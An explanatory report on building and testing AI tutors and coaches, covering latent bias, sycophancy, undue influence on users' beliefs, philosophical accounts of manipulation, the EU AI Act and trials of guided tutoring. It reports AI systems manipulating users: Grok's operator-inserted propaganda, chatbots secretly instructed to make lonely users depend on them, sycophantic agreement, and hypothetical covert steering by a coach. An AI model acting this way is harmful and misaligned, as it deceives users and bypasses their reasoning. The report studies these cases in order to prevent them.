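# Building and Testing AI Tutors and Coaches That Serve Users' Goals Without Undue Influence on Their Beliefs

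## Background: AI tutors, AI coaches and influence on beliefs

An AI tutor is a conversational assistant that helps a person learn a subject or skill. An AI coach is one that helps a person change a habit, such as smoking or going to bed too late. Both are built on large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Some are separate products run by a school or health company, and others are general chatbots that a user has asked for help with an exam or a diet. The operator is the company or institution that runs the assistant, and the stated goal is what the user has said they want from it.

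*Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?*, a research survey by Adak, Hazra and colleagues (2026), describes tutoring as a loop. The tutor estimates what the learner knows from what the learner has written, chooses a teaching move based on that estimate, and gets new evidence from the learner's next reply. A model trained only to be correct will usually give the full answer, whereas a good tutor often withholds it, asks a guiding question or points out a mistake. A coach can use the same loop for behaviour, where the evidence might be how many cigarettes the user smoked last week or when they went to bed.

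Many people already use assistants in these ways. OpenAI's *Learning Never Stops* (2026) reports as many as 70 million ChatGPT conversations a week in which people test what they know, for example by attempting a problem and asking for a check. This is the company's own figure, and it measures use rather than learning. *Americans and AI 2026*, an independent Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 US adults (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), found that about half use chatbots and one in ten uses them for emotional support.

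### How a language model produces a reply

A large language model assigns a probability to every token (a word or a fragment of one) that could come next in a text. To produce a reply, the software draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again, repeating this until it draws a token that marks the end. Changing the probabilities, or the text they depend on, therefore changes what the user reads.

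The probabilities first come from training on a very large body of writing. Developers have the model repeatedly predict the next token and adjust its internal numbers to make the true continuation more likely. This teaches the model grammar and facts, along with its sources' habits of emphasis, such as which side of a dispute usually comes first and which adjectives usually describe a picket line. A slant that comes from training and that nobody requested in the conversation is a latent bias. *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions* (Shu, Karell and colleagues, 2026) points out that such leanings can enter at several stages of training and can be hard to remove.

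After this first stage, a model can continue text but does not reliably answer questions, so developers train it further on human ratings. Usually, people compare two replies to the same request and mark the better one. A second model learns to predict their choices and scores new replies. Developers then adjust the assistant's model to make high-scoring replies more likely. In *Generating the Past*, Karell, Shu and colleagues (2025) suggest that this step helps explain why people find AI summaries easy to read.

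Ratings can also reward a reply for pleasing the reader. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) suggests that Claude gives way to users who push back partly because Anthropic trained it to be helpful and empathetic. To counter this, the company wrote artificial conversations about relationships, had the model produce two replies to each, and had another copy of Claude grade them against written principles. Claude Opus 4.7 then showed half the sycophancy rate of Opus 4.6 on relationship questions, but Anthropic does not credit the new training data alone because much else changed between the two models.

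The system prompt is the operator's instructions to the model. The software places it before the user's first message, usually hidden from the user, and the probability of every token the model then generates depends on it. A few lines can turn a general model into a tutor by telling it to ask what the student has tried, give one hint at a time and withhold the answer until the second attempt. Adak and colleagues note that a single prompt is now enough to create a fluent tutor, whereas the designers of earlier systems such as AutoTutor had to write all the subject knowledge and feedback rules by hand.

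An operator can also write other aims into the system prompt. In May 2025 the chatbot Grok began inserting claims about a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and sinus treatments. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) use the episode to illustrate the common worry that companies could steer what millions of users believe by altering system prompts or training. Users noticed Grok's blatant insertions, but a prompt that merely favoured some sources or arguments would be much harder to spot.

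Memory requires no change to the model. The software saves notes on earlier conversations, or a profile of the user, and adds them to the model's input when a new conversation begins. If a student struggled with fractions in March, a tutor can then take that into account in May, and a coach can avoid repeating a plan that failed at weekends. The notes may also record the user's politics, faith or low moods. Velez and colleagues observe that replies personalised in this way could increase users' trust and, with it, the AI's power to persuade them.

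### How learning facts can change an opinion

Suppose a student preparing for a history exam asks a tutor about the Seattle General Strike of 1919. The tutor replies that some 65,000 workers from several industries stopped work from 6 to 11 February, in the first general strike in the United States. Every fact is right, but a reply of a few hundred words has to leave most things out, and it could open with either the workers' grievances or the disruption to the city. The student learns the facts and passes the exam, but also comes away with a more favorable view of present-day strikes.

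The student's beliefs about how the strike unfolded are target beliefs, which the student asked to acquire. The opinion about present-day strikes is a side belief, which the student never mentioned. Experiments with AI-written summaries of this strike have found effects on both kinds of belief. Karell and colleagues found that people who read the AI-written summaries recalled more facts than people who read human-written texts. Shu and colleagues found that accurate AI-written summaries, produced without any instruction to take sides, left readers with more liberal opinions than Wikipedia did. The participants read fixed texts, so applying these results to a live conversation with a tutor is an inference.

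Persuasion is any attempt to change a person's beliefs or behaviour, including by good evidence. For example, a coach that explains the research on nicotine patches to a doubtful smoker is persuading, and the smoker may welcome it.

Manipulation is influence that bypasses a person's reasoning, often while hiding its aim. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who feels alone and a chatbot secretly instructed to make people depend on it. The chatbot offers itself as the one place to turn. The user cannot properly weigh that offer without knowing its purpose.

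The history student's case fits neither description well. Nobody tried to change the student's view of strikes, and the tutor's reply had no hidden purpose. Designers therefore need a broader idea, undue influence, which covers both influence on beliefs that the user's goal does not justify and influence by means the user could not reasonably accept. Not every side effect is undue, since a student who learns how a strike went may have found a good reason to think again about strikes.

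### Reading the statistics

Judging whether an AI assistant caused a change requires comparing people who used it with similar people who did not. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic, such as carbon capture or gene editing, and write an essay on it. They randomly assigned students to computer labs and randomly chose which lab allowed AI. If the students had chosen for themselves, the keenest AI users would have ended up in one group, and any gap in scores might have come from other differences between the groups. The students without AI formed the control group, whose results show how the others would probably have done without it.

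Everyone then took a test unaided. The control group answered 56.3 percent of the questions correctly, and the students with access to AI scored 7.2 percentage points higher. Points on different tests are hard to compare, so researchers divide the difference by the standard deviation (SD), a measure of how widely scores spread around their average. The gain here was 0.28 SD, which implies that one SD was about 26 points. If scores follow a bell curve, a gain of that size moves a student from the middle of the control group to above roughly 61 percent of it. Contractor and Reyes cite a median effect of 0.10 SD across 747 randomised trials in education, so this gain is large for the field.

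The estimated gain of 7.2 points is the difference between everyone who was free to use AI and everyone who was not, although only about 70 percent of the first group used it. This intention-to-treat estimate is useful to an operator or a university, which can offer a tool but cannot make people use it. The estimated gain was 10.4 points for students who used AI because the rules let them.

Any such number would have been somewhat different with other participants. A 95 percent confidence interval expresses that uncertainty as a range, calculated by a method that would capture the true effect in about 95 of 100 repetitions of the study. Contractor and Reyes pooled 14 other studies of AI and learning and found an average gain of 0.19 SD, with an interval from 0.08 to 0.29. The range excludes zero, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation, but the true average could be less than half the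 estimate. In their own trial, the gain had shrunk to 3.9 points a week later, and a 95 percent interval for it includes zero, which leaves open whether any gain remained. The width of the interval matters when someone reports that an assistant "did not change" its users' beliefs, because only a narrow interval around zero is good evidence that an effect is absent or small.

Belief ratings work in the same units, but there are two ways to average the shifts. If one student moves 10 points towards approving of strikes and another moves 10 points away, the average signed shift, which keeps the direction, is zero, while the average absolute shift, which ignores it, is 10. A signed average can therefore hide real movement. An absolute average also counts small, random changes in people's answers, since they seldom give exactly the same rating twice, so it too needs a control group.

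### The gap in the evidence

Few studies have used these methods to measure both learning and unrequested belief change. Trials of tutors usually measure only learning. *StudentBench* (2026) tested 2,383 people on questions from the GRE, an admissions exam for graduate study, and found the gains from AI tutoring statistically equivalent to those from expert human tutors. *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026) covered 7,200 students and evaluated the tools with proctored exams. Contractor and Reyes went slightly further by asking students who had used AI how much it had changed their scores, and students who had not used it how much it would have changed theirs. Both groups expected a benefit, and the students who had worked without AI overestimated it. The question concerned a belief about AI, but they asked it to check how accurate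 students' expectations were.

The wider literature has the same gap. Adak and colleagues coded 88 studies of AI tutors for seven elements, including a model of the learner, a teaching policy and an outcome for the learner or the task. Only 34 of the studies measured such an outcome, and none of the seven elements is a change in the learner's other beliefs. Newer instruments measure more than test scores but still don't cover those beliefs. For example, the measurement suite that OpenAI announced in March 2026 is meant to track persistence, motivation and creative problem-solving, according to Axios' *OpenAI tests ChatGPT's human learning impact* (2026).

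Trials of influence usually test a model instructed to persuade instead. Velez and colleagues report that nearly all the evidence comes from survey experiments in which people are paid to discuss a set political topic with such a chatbot. These experiments may overstate the influence of an ordinary assistant, because few users raise the topic in question. They may also understate it, because participants talk once with an unfamiliar chatbot, while a user may talk with the same tutor or coach for months. In *DeliberationBench* (2026), which is closer to everyday use, people's views changed after they discussed policy issues with six different models. But those participants had set out to discuss policy, whereas for the history student it came up incidentally.

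Anthropic sampled a million conversations with Claude and found that about 6 percent sought personal guidance, most often on health and wellness. The company could count the topics and grade the replies, but it acknowledges that it cannot tell from transcripts whether Claude changed anyone's mind.

*Measuring Models' Manipulation*, a 2026 commentary in the newsletter of the education company DeepLearning.AI, discusses the experiment by Shen and colleagues on hidden instructions. It notes that the researchers did not analyse cases in which a model designed to serve the user's interests changed the user's beliefs. It argues that such an analysis would be directly relevant to the use of AI to learn a skill, master a body of knowledge or live more healthily. For a tutor or coach, this means recording both how far each person got with their goal and which of that person's other beliefs changed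 along the way.

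## Deciding which belief changes the user has asked for and which are undue

Teaching a student about the Seattle strike means changing what they believe about it, and a smoker who is sure they cannot quit may have to give up that belief before they will try. Designers therefore cannot protect users by forbidding an assistant to change their beliefs.

Such a rule would also do harm if developers built it into training. In *AI is changing our minds. When is that a good thing?*, Kroner Dale, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt warn that rewarding models for keeping users' views the same might lead the models to prevent people from changing their minds, even when they want to. A model could earn the reward by leaving out the evidence a user most needs, or by sycophantically agreeing with whatever the user already thinks. Many users want help changing. In *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms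 from Persuasive Generative AI*, El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024) point to the demand for educational coaching, weight management and skill development, where people knowingly submit to persuasion because they expect it to help them.

A designer has to work out which changes the user's goal calls for, and then whether the assistant brought them about by fair means.

### Target, supporting and side beliefs

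The classification below is this report's own, not an established taxonomy. It starts from the user's stated goal and adds a third category, supporting beliefs, to target and side beliefs. Supporting beliefs are those that pursuing the goal depends on.

| | Student preparing for a history exam | Person trying to quit smoking |
|---|---|---|
| Target beliefs | How long the Seattle strike lasted, who took part and why it ended | What withdrawal is like and how nicotine patches work |
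| Supporting beliefs | "I can learn this material if I practise" | "I am able to quit"; "one lapse does not mean I have failed" |
| Side beliefs | Whether present-day strikes are justified; how far to trust AI | Whether tobacco taxes should rise; "I am a weak person"; "I cannot cope without this coach" |

The category depends on what the user wants, not on the subject. If the student had asked for help deciding what to think about strikes, the opinion on present-day strikes would be part of the goal. Users also change their requests halfway through a conversation. An evaluator should write down the goal in the user's own words and sort the beliefs before looking at any results, because someone who has seen the results can make almost any shift look helpful.

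Supporting beliefs are the easiest to abuse. An operator could argue that a smoker must trust the coach in order to quit, and must keep subscribing in order to keep trusting it. Designers can check whether the goal would be harder to reach without the belief. Even if it would, the coach should encourage only as much confidence as the evidence supports. It may remind a smoker that they went four days without a cigarette last spring, but it should not tell them that quitting is easy. Students need some trust in a tutor to learn from it, but they can pass an exam without trusting it more than its accuracy warrants, so any trust beyond that is a side belief.

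This sorting determines only whether the goal justifies a change. How the tutor influences beliefs needs a separate test, because a tutor could change a target belief by inventing a casualty figure, which no student would accept.

### Three accounts of manipulation

Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, define manipulation as hidden influence. On their account, a manipulator intentionally and covertly steers someone's decision by exploiting weaknesses in how that person decides. An influence is hidden if the person is unaware of it and could not easily discover it by thinking about what was affecting them. Rational persuasion and coercion are open, since someone who hears an argument or a threat usually knows what the speaker is trying to do. A manipulator can lie, but can also play on guilt or frame true information to suit a known bias. Susser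 and colleagues do not regard nutrition labels as manipulative, because labels encourage people to stop and think. They find it plausible that a cafeteria manipulates its customers by putting the healthy food at eye level.

This definition fits an operator's secret instructions well, but it fits open influence less well. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), revised in March 2026, notes that people commonly call nagging, peer pressure and guilt trips manipulative even though their targets can hardly miss them. Susser and colleagues reply that the manipulator in such cases has usually tried to hide the strategy and failed. This explanation is hard to believe when a coach sends "I'm disappointed in you" after every missed run, because the message works even though its purpose is obvious.

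The definition also requires intention, so it leaves out latent bias. When readers of an accurate AI summary became more liberal than readers of Wikipedia, nobody had tried to change their views. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes several ways to handle such cases. The philosopher Michael Klenk holds that to manipulate someone, it is enough to disregard whether the method of influence reveals good reasons to them. A related proposal faults designers who took too little care to keep their system from influencing people manipulatively. On either view, an operator who knew of the strike experiments and never checked its own history tutor would bear some blame.

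Noggle, in *Manipulation* (2025), argues that manipulation is wrong because of what it does to a person's thinking. He defines it as influence that works by introducing a mistake into someone's mental states or processes. The mistake may be a false belief, but in earlier work he also counted emotions that do not fit the situation and too much attention to something barely relevant. He includes pressure as well, arguing that it succeeds when people act against their better judgement, as when a parent gives in to nagging.

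The point about attention is the most useful one for a tutor. A lesson on a strike with three paragraphs on disrupted deliveries and one line on wages may contain only true sentences and still distort the student's sense of what mattered. But judging it distorted requires a view of how much attention each side deserves, and historians may disagree about that. Philosophers also dispute whether manipulators must regard the mental state they induce as faulty or whether it must actually be faulty. The second reading is easier to apply to AI, because an evaluator can check a claim against evidence but cannot readily establish what a model treats as a good reason.

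Shlomo Cohen, who debates Noggle in a special issue of the Journal of Practical Ethics, doubts that manipulation is even typically bad. He considers soothing someone's insecurities by non-rational means to make a conversation easier a form of manipulation, but sees nothing wrong with it. A tutor who says "good question!" to a nervous student might be doing the same, which is a reason not to treat every warm phrase in a transcript as a violation.

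El-Sayed and colleagues define rational persuasion and manipulation in terms of a model's outputs, so an evaluator can apply the definitions without proving that anyone meant to manipulate. Both kinds of output are likely to change what users believe, prefer or do. Rationally persuasive outputs do so with relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence. Manipulative outputs exploit biases and mental shortcuts or misrepresent information, in ways likely to degrade the user's decision-making.

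The same paper distinguishes harm in the process of persuasion from harm in its outcome. Manipulation involves some harm in the process even if the outcome is good, because it fails to respect the person's ability to reason. Rational persuasion can respect that ability and still end badly. The paper gives the example of someone who follows sound advice to feed a child a nutritious meal without knowing that the child is allergic to an ingredient. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) applies this distinction by counting manipulative cues in a model's messages and separately recording changes in people's beliefs and behaviour.

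El-Sayed and colleagues admit that persuasion and manipulation are hard to separate in practice. A fitness coach may cite the proven benefits of exercise and shame the client about their body in the same session, so evaluators will often have to judge individual sentences rather than label a whole conversation.

### Fear the user has agreed to

Suppose a smoker tells a coach, "When I'm about to give in, scare me." That night the smoker reports a craving, and the coach describes what emphysema does to a person's breathing.

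The coach hides nothing, so Susser and colleagues' definition does not apply. For Noggle, the answer depends on whether the fear fits the danger. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that graphic portrayals of the risks of smoking are not obviously manipulative, even when they teach the viewer nothing new. Vivid fear may be an accurate response to a serious disease. If the coach instead claims that one more cigarette will probably cause cancer, it has induced a false belief and a fear based on it. El-Sayed and colleagues also accept that emotion can be part of rational thought, so the description could pass their test for the process. The outcome might still be bad, for example if the user becomes too anxious to sleep and smokes to calm down.

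The smoker's agreement matters, but it covers only fear about smoking, not shame about their weight or dread of losing the coach. They also agreed while calm, and might feel differently late at night. A careful designer would check from time to time that the user still agrees, let them end the arrangement by saying so, and hold the frightening content to the same standard of accuracy as everything else.

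### Secret steering for the user's own good

Suppose the operator of a sleep coach has secretly instructed the model to get users to spend more time with friends. The operator expects this to benefit users, and may be right.

Shen and colleagues created a similar situation in their experiment by giving some chatbots hidden aims meant to benefit the user. Their taxonomy separates whether something is manipulation from whether it is wrong. To judge whether it is wrong, they consider who benefits, how vulnerable the user is, whether the user can reverse the step and how much power each side has. They add that what is good for society may still be paternalistic towards the individual.

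Susser and colleagues would count the sleep coach as manipulative if it exploits a weakness such as loneliness, though they accept that a greater benefit can sometimes justify the harm of manipulation. If the coach only mentions friends often and truthfully, Noggle's account is less likely to count this as manipulation, because the user may have made no mistake. Under El-Sayed and colleagues' scheme, a coach that used manipulative techniques would do harm in the process even if the outcome were good.

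The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses a harder example. A woman who has decided to leave an abusive partner is tempted to go back, and a friend manipulates her into staying away. The friend's act seems justified on balance, but it would have been better to find an honest way to help. The philosopher Massimo Renzo argues that even a well-meaning manipulator imposes an end on the other person, by treating her happiness as a goal without leaving her free to decide whether and how to pursue her own goals.

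A coach can nearly always steer a user honestly. It can say in its first message, "I'll also suggest seeing people during the day, because I think it may help. Tell me if you'd rather I didn't." If the steering would stop working once the user read that message, it depends on the user not knowing about it, and the operator should drop it. This test resembles the scholar Alan Strudler's partial definition of manipulation, which counts an influence as manipulative if it succeeds only because the person is unaware of how it works.

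### Four ways to judge a measured shift

The accounts of manipulation apply to an assistant's actions. An evaluator may instead start with a measured change in users' views, such as an eight-point rise in approval of strikes after a week of tutoring, and must decide whether it is a concern.

Accuracy is the natural standard for target beliefs. Whether the strike lasted from 6 to 11 February is a matter of fact, and a tutor that moved a student towards the right dates did its job. Many supporting beliefs can also be checked, at least roughly. For example, a smoker's confidence about quitting can be compared with their record of earlier attempts. But checking accuracy can't settle whether strikes are justified, because that depends partly on values. It can also miss bad methods, since a weak argument sometimes leads to a true conclusion.

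For opinions, the evaluator can tell users what happened and ask whether they stand by the change. The history student might read, "Your approval of strikes rose by eight points, and the tutor's account opened with the workers' grievances." The student might answer, "Yes, because I hadn't known about the wages," which is a reason they can defend, or might feel tricked, which is evidence of undue influence. This standard respects users' authority over their own minds, but the new opinion may itself make the change seem reasonable, and people may be reluctant to admit that wording swayed them.

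General impressions of a conversation are a poor substitute for an answer to that question. In *DeliberationBench*, participants rated DeepSeek-V3 as accurate, compelling and enjoyable, and rated GPT-5 significantly lower on most of these qualities. But the models did not differ significantly overall in how they affected users' beliefs.

Comparing the AI tutor with good human teachers avoids some of these problems. If the human teachers' students also become more sympathetic to strikes, the shift probably comes from learning about the subject. If only the AI's students do, something about the tutor may be causing the shift and needs to be identified. A trial such as StudentBench, which compared AI tutoring with expert human tutoring, could provide this baseline by adding questions about side beliefs.

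Human teachers also have slants, but these differ from teacher to teacher, and each teacher reaches relatively few students. One model may teach millions, and switching to another may not help much, because political biases are highly correlated across models, according to earlier work cited in *DeliberationBench*. An influence that would be tolerable from one teacher may therefore be more concerning from an assistant, even if it moves each student's opinion by the same amount.

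### DeliberationBench and the standard of balanced discussion

The remaining standard is whether a shift resembles those that occur when people consider an issue carefully together. A deliberative poll measures such shifts. James Fishkin developed the method at Stanford University in the 1980s, and organisers have since used it more than 150 times in 50 countries. They survey a random sample of citizens and give them balanced briefing materials. The participants discuss proposals in small groups with people who may disagree, question competing experts and then take the survey again.

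*DeliberationBench* uses the opinion changes from four such polls, held in the United States between 2019 and 2023 with a total of 2,460 participants. The polls covered 65 proposals on taxes and benefits, voting, climate and energy, and the behaviour of AI chatbots. The researchers recruited 4,088 other Americans and randomly assigned each to one of 12 topics and one of six models: GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4, Grok 4, Llama 4 Scout or DeepSeek V3.1. Each person had a 75 percent chance of discussing the assigned topic with the chatbot. The rest formed a control group and discussed travel with it instead. Everyone rated the proposals from 0 to 10 before and after the conversation. The policy conversations lasted ten minutes on average.

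About 44 percent of those who discussed policy said the conversation had changed their views. Individual ratings moved by an average of 0.94 points on the general policy questions and 1.30 on the questions about chatbots. These averages count shifts in either direction, so random changes in people's answers inflate them.

The main result was that proposals that gained support in the deliberative polls also tended to gain support after conversations with AI, and those that lost support in the polls tended to lose it after the conversations. If there were no real link, an association this strong would appear about 2 percent of the time for the general policy questions and 1 percent for those about chatbots. The travel group showed no such association. This comparison was especially important because half of the 12 topics concerned chatbots, and merely using one might have changed people's opinions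 of them.

Polarisation did not fall, however. In the original polls, the standard deviation of people's ratings shrank by 0.13 points as their views drew closer together. After the AI conversations it grew by 0.11 points on general policy and 0.10 on chatbots, although the difference from the travel group was not statistically significant. The gap between the average Democrat and the average Republican narrowed by 0.31 points in the polls but barely changed after the AI conversations. The researchers suspect sycophancy, since a chatbot may be more likely than a fellow citizen from the other party to tell users what they want to hear, but they did not test this. If they are right, an assistant could push users further apart without changing the average opinion.

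Kroner Dale and colleagues do not want developers to train models to match the polls. Similar results do not show that people changed their minds in similar ways, since a model could move users in the same direction with faulty arguments or only one side of the story. A different random sample of citizens might also have moved somewhat differently, so a model trained to reproduce the poll results exactly would partly be learning noise. And if an AI told users an important fact that the poll's participants never heard, their opinions could rightly move the other way, but training would penalise the model for it. The researchers therefore treat a correlation of zero or below as a cause for concern but do not claim that a perfect correlation would be ideal.

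They also acknowledge that experts had to choose what went into the briefing materials, that all the data come from the United States, and that polls go out of date. They left out immigration and other issues on which the relevant information had changed since the last poll.

The benchmark could help the operator of an economics tutor judge whether students' views on tax were moving in a worrying direction. It cannot be used to assess beliefs such as "I am a weak person", because citizens do not deliberate about those. It also compares averages over many people and proposals, so it cannot show whether one student's change of mind was reasonable.

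Different kinds of belief need different standards. Accuracy should come first for target and supporting beliefs. For side beliefs, a comparison with human teaching can show whether the assistant is the likely cause of a change. The user's considered response matters most in deciding whether that change is acceptable. Deliberative polls provide a further check on the political questions they cover.

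### What the EU AI Act prohibits

The legal minimum in the EU is much less demanding than any of these standards. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* summarises two relevant bans in Article 5 of the Act. Article 5(1)(a) covers AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, and Article 5(1)(b) covers systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to a person's age, disability or social or economic situation.

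Both bans also require that the system materially distort someone's behaviour and cause, or be reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. Under point (a), it must also appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision, so that they decide something they otherwise would not have. An operator need not intend the distortion, because the article covers systems with that effect as well as those with that objective. Even so, the word "purposefully" makes it arguable whether the article covers a slant that nobody designed.

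The Act's recitals explain its aims and help with interpretation. The text in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents* covers harms that accumulate over time, which matters for a coach used for months. *Recital 29* allows lawful medical treatment that meets medical standards, for example with the patient's explicit consent. A clinic's stop-smoking programme might qualify, but a general chatbot does not become medical treatment because a user asks it for help quitting. The recital also states that common and legitimate commercial practices, such as lawful advertising, are not in themselves harmful manipulation.

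The bans have applied since 2 February 2025. Two days later, the European Commission published its interpretation in *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025). The German regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, notes in *Prohibited practices* that these guidelines are not binding and that Article 5 requires a separate assessment of each case. The law firm CMS's *EU Commission issues guidelines on prohibited AI practices* lists physical, psychological, financial and economic harm among the kinds that count. Fines can reach 35 million euros or 7 percent of a company's worldwide annual turnover.

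The history tutor almost certainly falls outside the bans, because it shifted an opinion only slightly and nobody could easily point to a distorted decision or a significant harm. A coach that deceived an isolated user into giving up treatment would be a much stronger candidate for a ban. Article 5 permits a great deal of influence between these two cases that users would still object to. Akbulut and colleagues deliberately measure outcomes below the "significant harm" threshold, partly because causing serious harm in an experiment would be unethical and partly because small harms to many people may add up to a large one for society.

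### Objections from paternalism and from the impossibility of neutral teaching

Sorting people's beliefs for them can look paternalistic. If learning the history of a strike leads an adult student to reconsider their views on strikes, a designer has no right to classify those views as "side beliefs" and try to prevent the change.

However, the label does not justify preventing anything. The student may discuss present-day strikes whenever they like, and asking to do so widens the goal. The restriction applies to the assistant and its operator, who should not choose a direction for the student's opinions without being asked. This argument is weaker for children, because a school or parent sets much of a child's goal. The child has therefore asked for less of what the tutor does and may be less able to object to the rest.

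Evaluators may also call an influence manipulative because they dislike the beliefs people ended up with. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a similar complaint by Sarah Skwire about two economists' book on deceptive marketing. She suspects that they call sales practices manipulative because consumers make choices the economists consider irrational. Evaluators can guard against this by setting their standards in advance and applying them equally to belief changes in either direction.

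Others object that neutral teaching is impossible, so it is unfair to blame a tutor for having a slant. A lesson on the strike, for example, must present something first. Defenders of nudging make the same point about surgeons, who must describe an operation by its survival rate or its death rate, and must put one first even if they give both.

Every lesson has some slant, but that does not entitle an operator to choose one that serves its own politics. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes a similar point with the example of a man on his way to a job interview on a crowded subway train. He cannot avoid bumping into other passengers, but he still may not shove a rival candidate out of the door.

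The story does not settle latent bias, where nobody is deliberately pushing a belief. An evaluator can study this bias by comparing two accounts, without first finding a neutral one. Shu and colleagues compared a Wikipedia article with AI summaries and did not have to show that Wikipedia was free of bias. Both accounts were accurate, so some of the difference in readers' opinions must have come from how the writers or the model selected and worded the facts. An operator who finds such a difference in its own tutor can give students both accounts, or tell them which one the lesson follows and what the other would have put first.

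## Designing a tutor that improves the user's own skill

A tutor can influence its users fairly and still fail to teach them. Someone who asks for help with algebra usually wants to solve equations in an exam, where the tutor will not be available. Designers therefore have to judge a tutor by what its users can later do without it, rather than by how good its answers look during the lesson.

### Why correct answers may teach little

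Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024), in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, tested two AI tutors on nearly 1,000 high school students. According to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*, the trial took place in about fifty mathematics classes in Turkey in autumn 2023 and lasted four 90-minute sessions. Some students practised without AI, while others used GPT Base or GPT Tutor. Both tutors ran on GPT-4. GPT Base worked like ordinary ChatGPT, but GPT Tutor was prompted to give hints prepared by teachers and withhold the solution.

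Students using GPT Base earned grades 48 percent higher on the practice problems than students who had no AI, and those using GPT Tutor earned grades 127 percent higher. When everyone was then tested without the tools, the GPT Base students did 17 percent worse than students who had never had AI. The hints in GPT Tutor largely removed this harm but did not improve test scores. KQED's *Kids who use ChatGPT as a study assistant do worse on tests* reports that students who had practised on their own matched the GPT Tutor group's scores.

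Bastani and colleagues concluded that students had used GPT Base as a "crutch". *Examining Variation in How Guided AI Tutors Resolve Student Impasses* (Ahtisham, Vanacore and colleagues, 2026) describes a theory from the 1980s that would explain the damage. Kurt VanLehn proposed that people learn when they get stuck and have to repair the gap in their knowledge, and that they can reuse the repair on later problems. A student who receives the solution as soon as they get stuck doesn't make that repair. They may remember some of what they read, as readers of the AI-written strike summaries did, but solving problems also takes practice.

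GPT-4 is now several generations old. Newer models make far fewer mathematical mistakes, but students can copy a correct solution as easily as a wrong one, so better models will not necessarily solve this problem. The meta-analysis *Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education* found no significant difference in learning between model versions, but the two it discusses, ChatGPT-3.5 and ChatGPT-4, are both old.

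The way students use a model seems to matter more. In Contractor and Reyes's trial, access to ordinary ChatGPT, running GPT-4o, raised unaided test scores. A research assistant read the chat logs and found that 61 percent of the students who used AI worked with it, mainly by asking for explanations, 9 percent had it do the work for them, and 27 percent did both. The students who delegated the work submitted essays that graders rated 1.5 SD above the control group's, but the essays they wrote without AI a week later were slightly worse than the control group's. The students who had worked with the AI still scored 0.24 SD higher than the control group on the second test, but that estimate is too imprecise to rule out chance.

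These students chose how to use the AI, and the ones who asked for explanations may already have been keener to learn. Contractor and Reyes therefore looked for experiments that randomly steered learners towards different uses of the same tool, and found six. In four, steering learners towards doing more of the work themselves raised later test scores by 0.13 to 0.78 SD. One of the four is the Turkish trial, in which GPT Tutor's users scored 0.18 SD above GPT Base's. In the fifth, students learned no more from a tutor with built-in guidance than from ChatGPT. In the sixth, written advice led students to paste in fewer questions but did not improve their exam scores.

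Evidence from ordinary use, outside experiments, is also concerning. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) examines millions of interactions on a commercial mathematics platform over almost three years after ChatGPT's release, and concludes that generative AI reduced both the time students spent studying and how much they learned from it. The students were not randomly assigned to use AI, so the conclusion depends on comparing problems that AI could solve more or less easily, and supervised and unsupervised work. The paper also cites three experiments by Liu and colleagues in which people did better at mathematics and reading with AI help, but were less persistent and less successful once they had to work alone.

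### How a guided tutor works

Suppose a student expands 3(x − 2) = 12 as 3x − 2 = 12. A guided tutor first identifies the likely error, which is that the student multiplied only the first term in the brackets. It then gives a hint, such as "What does the 3 multiply?", and waits for another attempt. If the student writes 3x − 6 = 12 and finds x = 6, the tutor asks why the 2 became a 6, since the student may have guessed. Finally, it sets a similar problem without a hint. If the student fails, the tutor's next hint should be more specific, and if they succeed, it should offer less help from then on.

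Researchers who study human teachers call this adjustment contingent tutoring. It addresses what Kenneth Koedinger and Vincent Aleven named the assistance dilemma. Too much help takes away the work that produces learning, while too little leaves the student stuck until they give up. The right amount depends on the student and changes during the lesson.

Ahtisham and colleagues studied a chemistry tutor designed to do all this through its system prompt. The prompt instructs GPT-4o to act as a problem-solving coach, never solve the problem, ask one question at a time and write no more than three sentences. The model must not praise incorrect answers, and it must give increasingly specific hints after a mistake. The prompt also contains four scripted questions with their correct answers, so the model can check a student's replies against them.

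To see what the prompt contributed, the researchers took 150 moments when real students had got stuck and generated replies from three versions of the tutor. A version with little guidance gave the answer directly in 50.7 percent of its replies. A version with an added rule against giving answers responded with a follow-up question every time. Only the version with the full prompt varied its responses to suit the situation. Designers who simply forbid answers may therefore end up with a tutor that only asks questions.

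The researchers then analysed 1,260 real sessions with the full tutor. Students made a conceptual error, expressed uncertainty or asked for help in 6,630 of their 20,462 messages. Each additional turn a student stayed stuck lowered the odds of a fully correct next answer by 12.7 percent. Questions helped most when a student first ran into trouble and became less useful after that, while addressing the error directly became more useful. When a scripted question had failed, students recovered 28.1 percent of the time if the tutor repeated it and 39.8 percent of the time if it addressed their mistake instead. Many of the students who left early had been stuck on repeated questions about concepts and never reached the calculation.

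The tutor did not choose its responses at random, so it may have repeated questions in situations that were already harder. A correct next answer is also weaker evidence of learning than a later test. Still, the results suggest that, instead of relying only on a prompt that asks for more specific hints, an operator could have software count how many turns a student has been stuck. After a set number, the software could instruct the model to stop questioning and point out the error, and later to work through one step.

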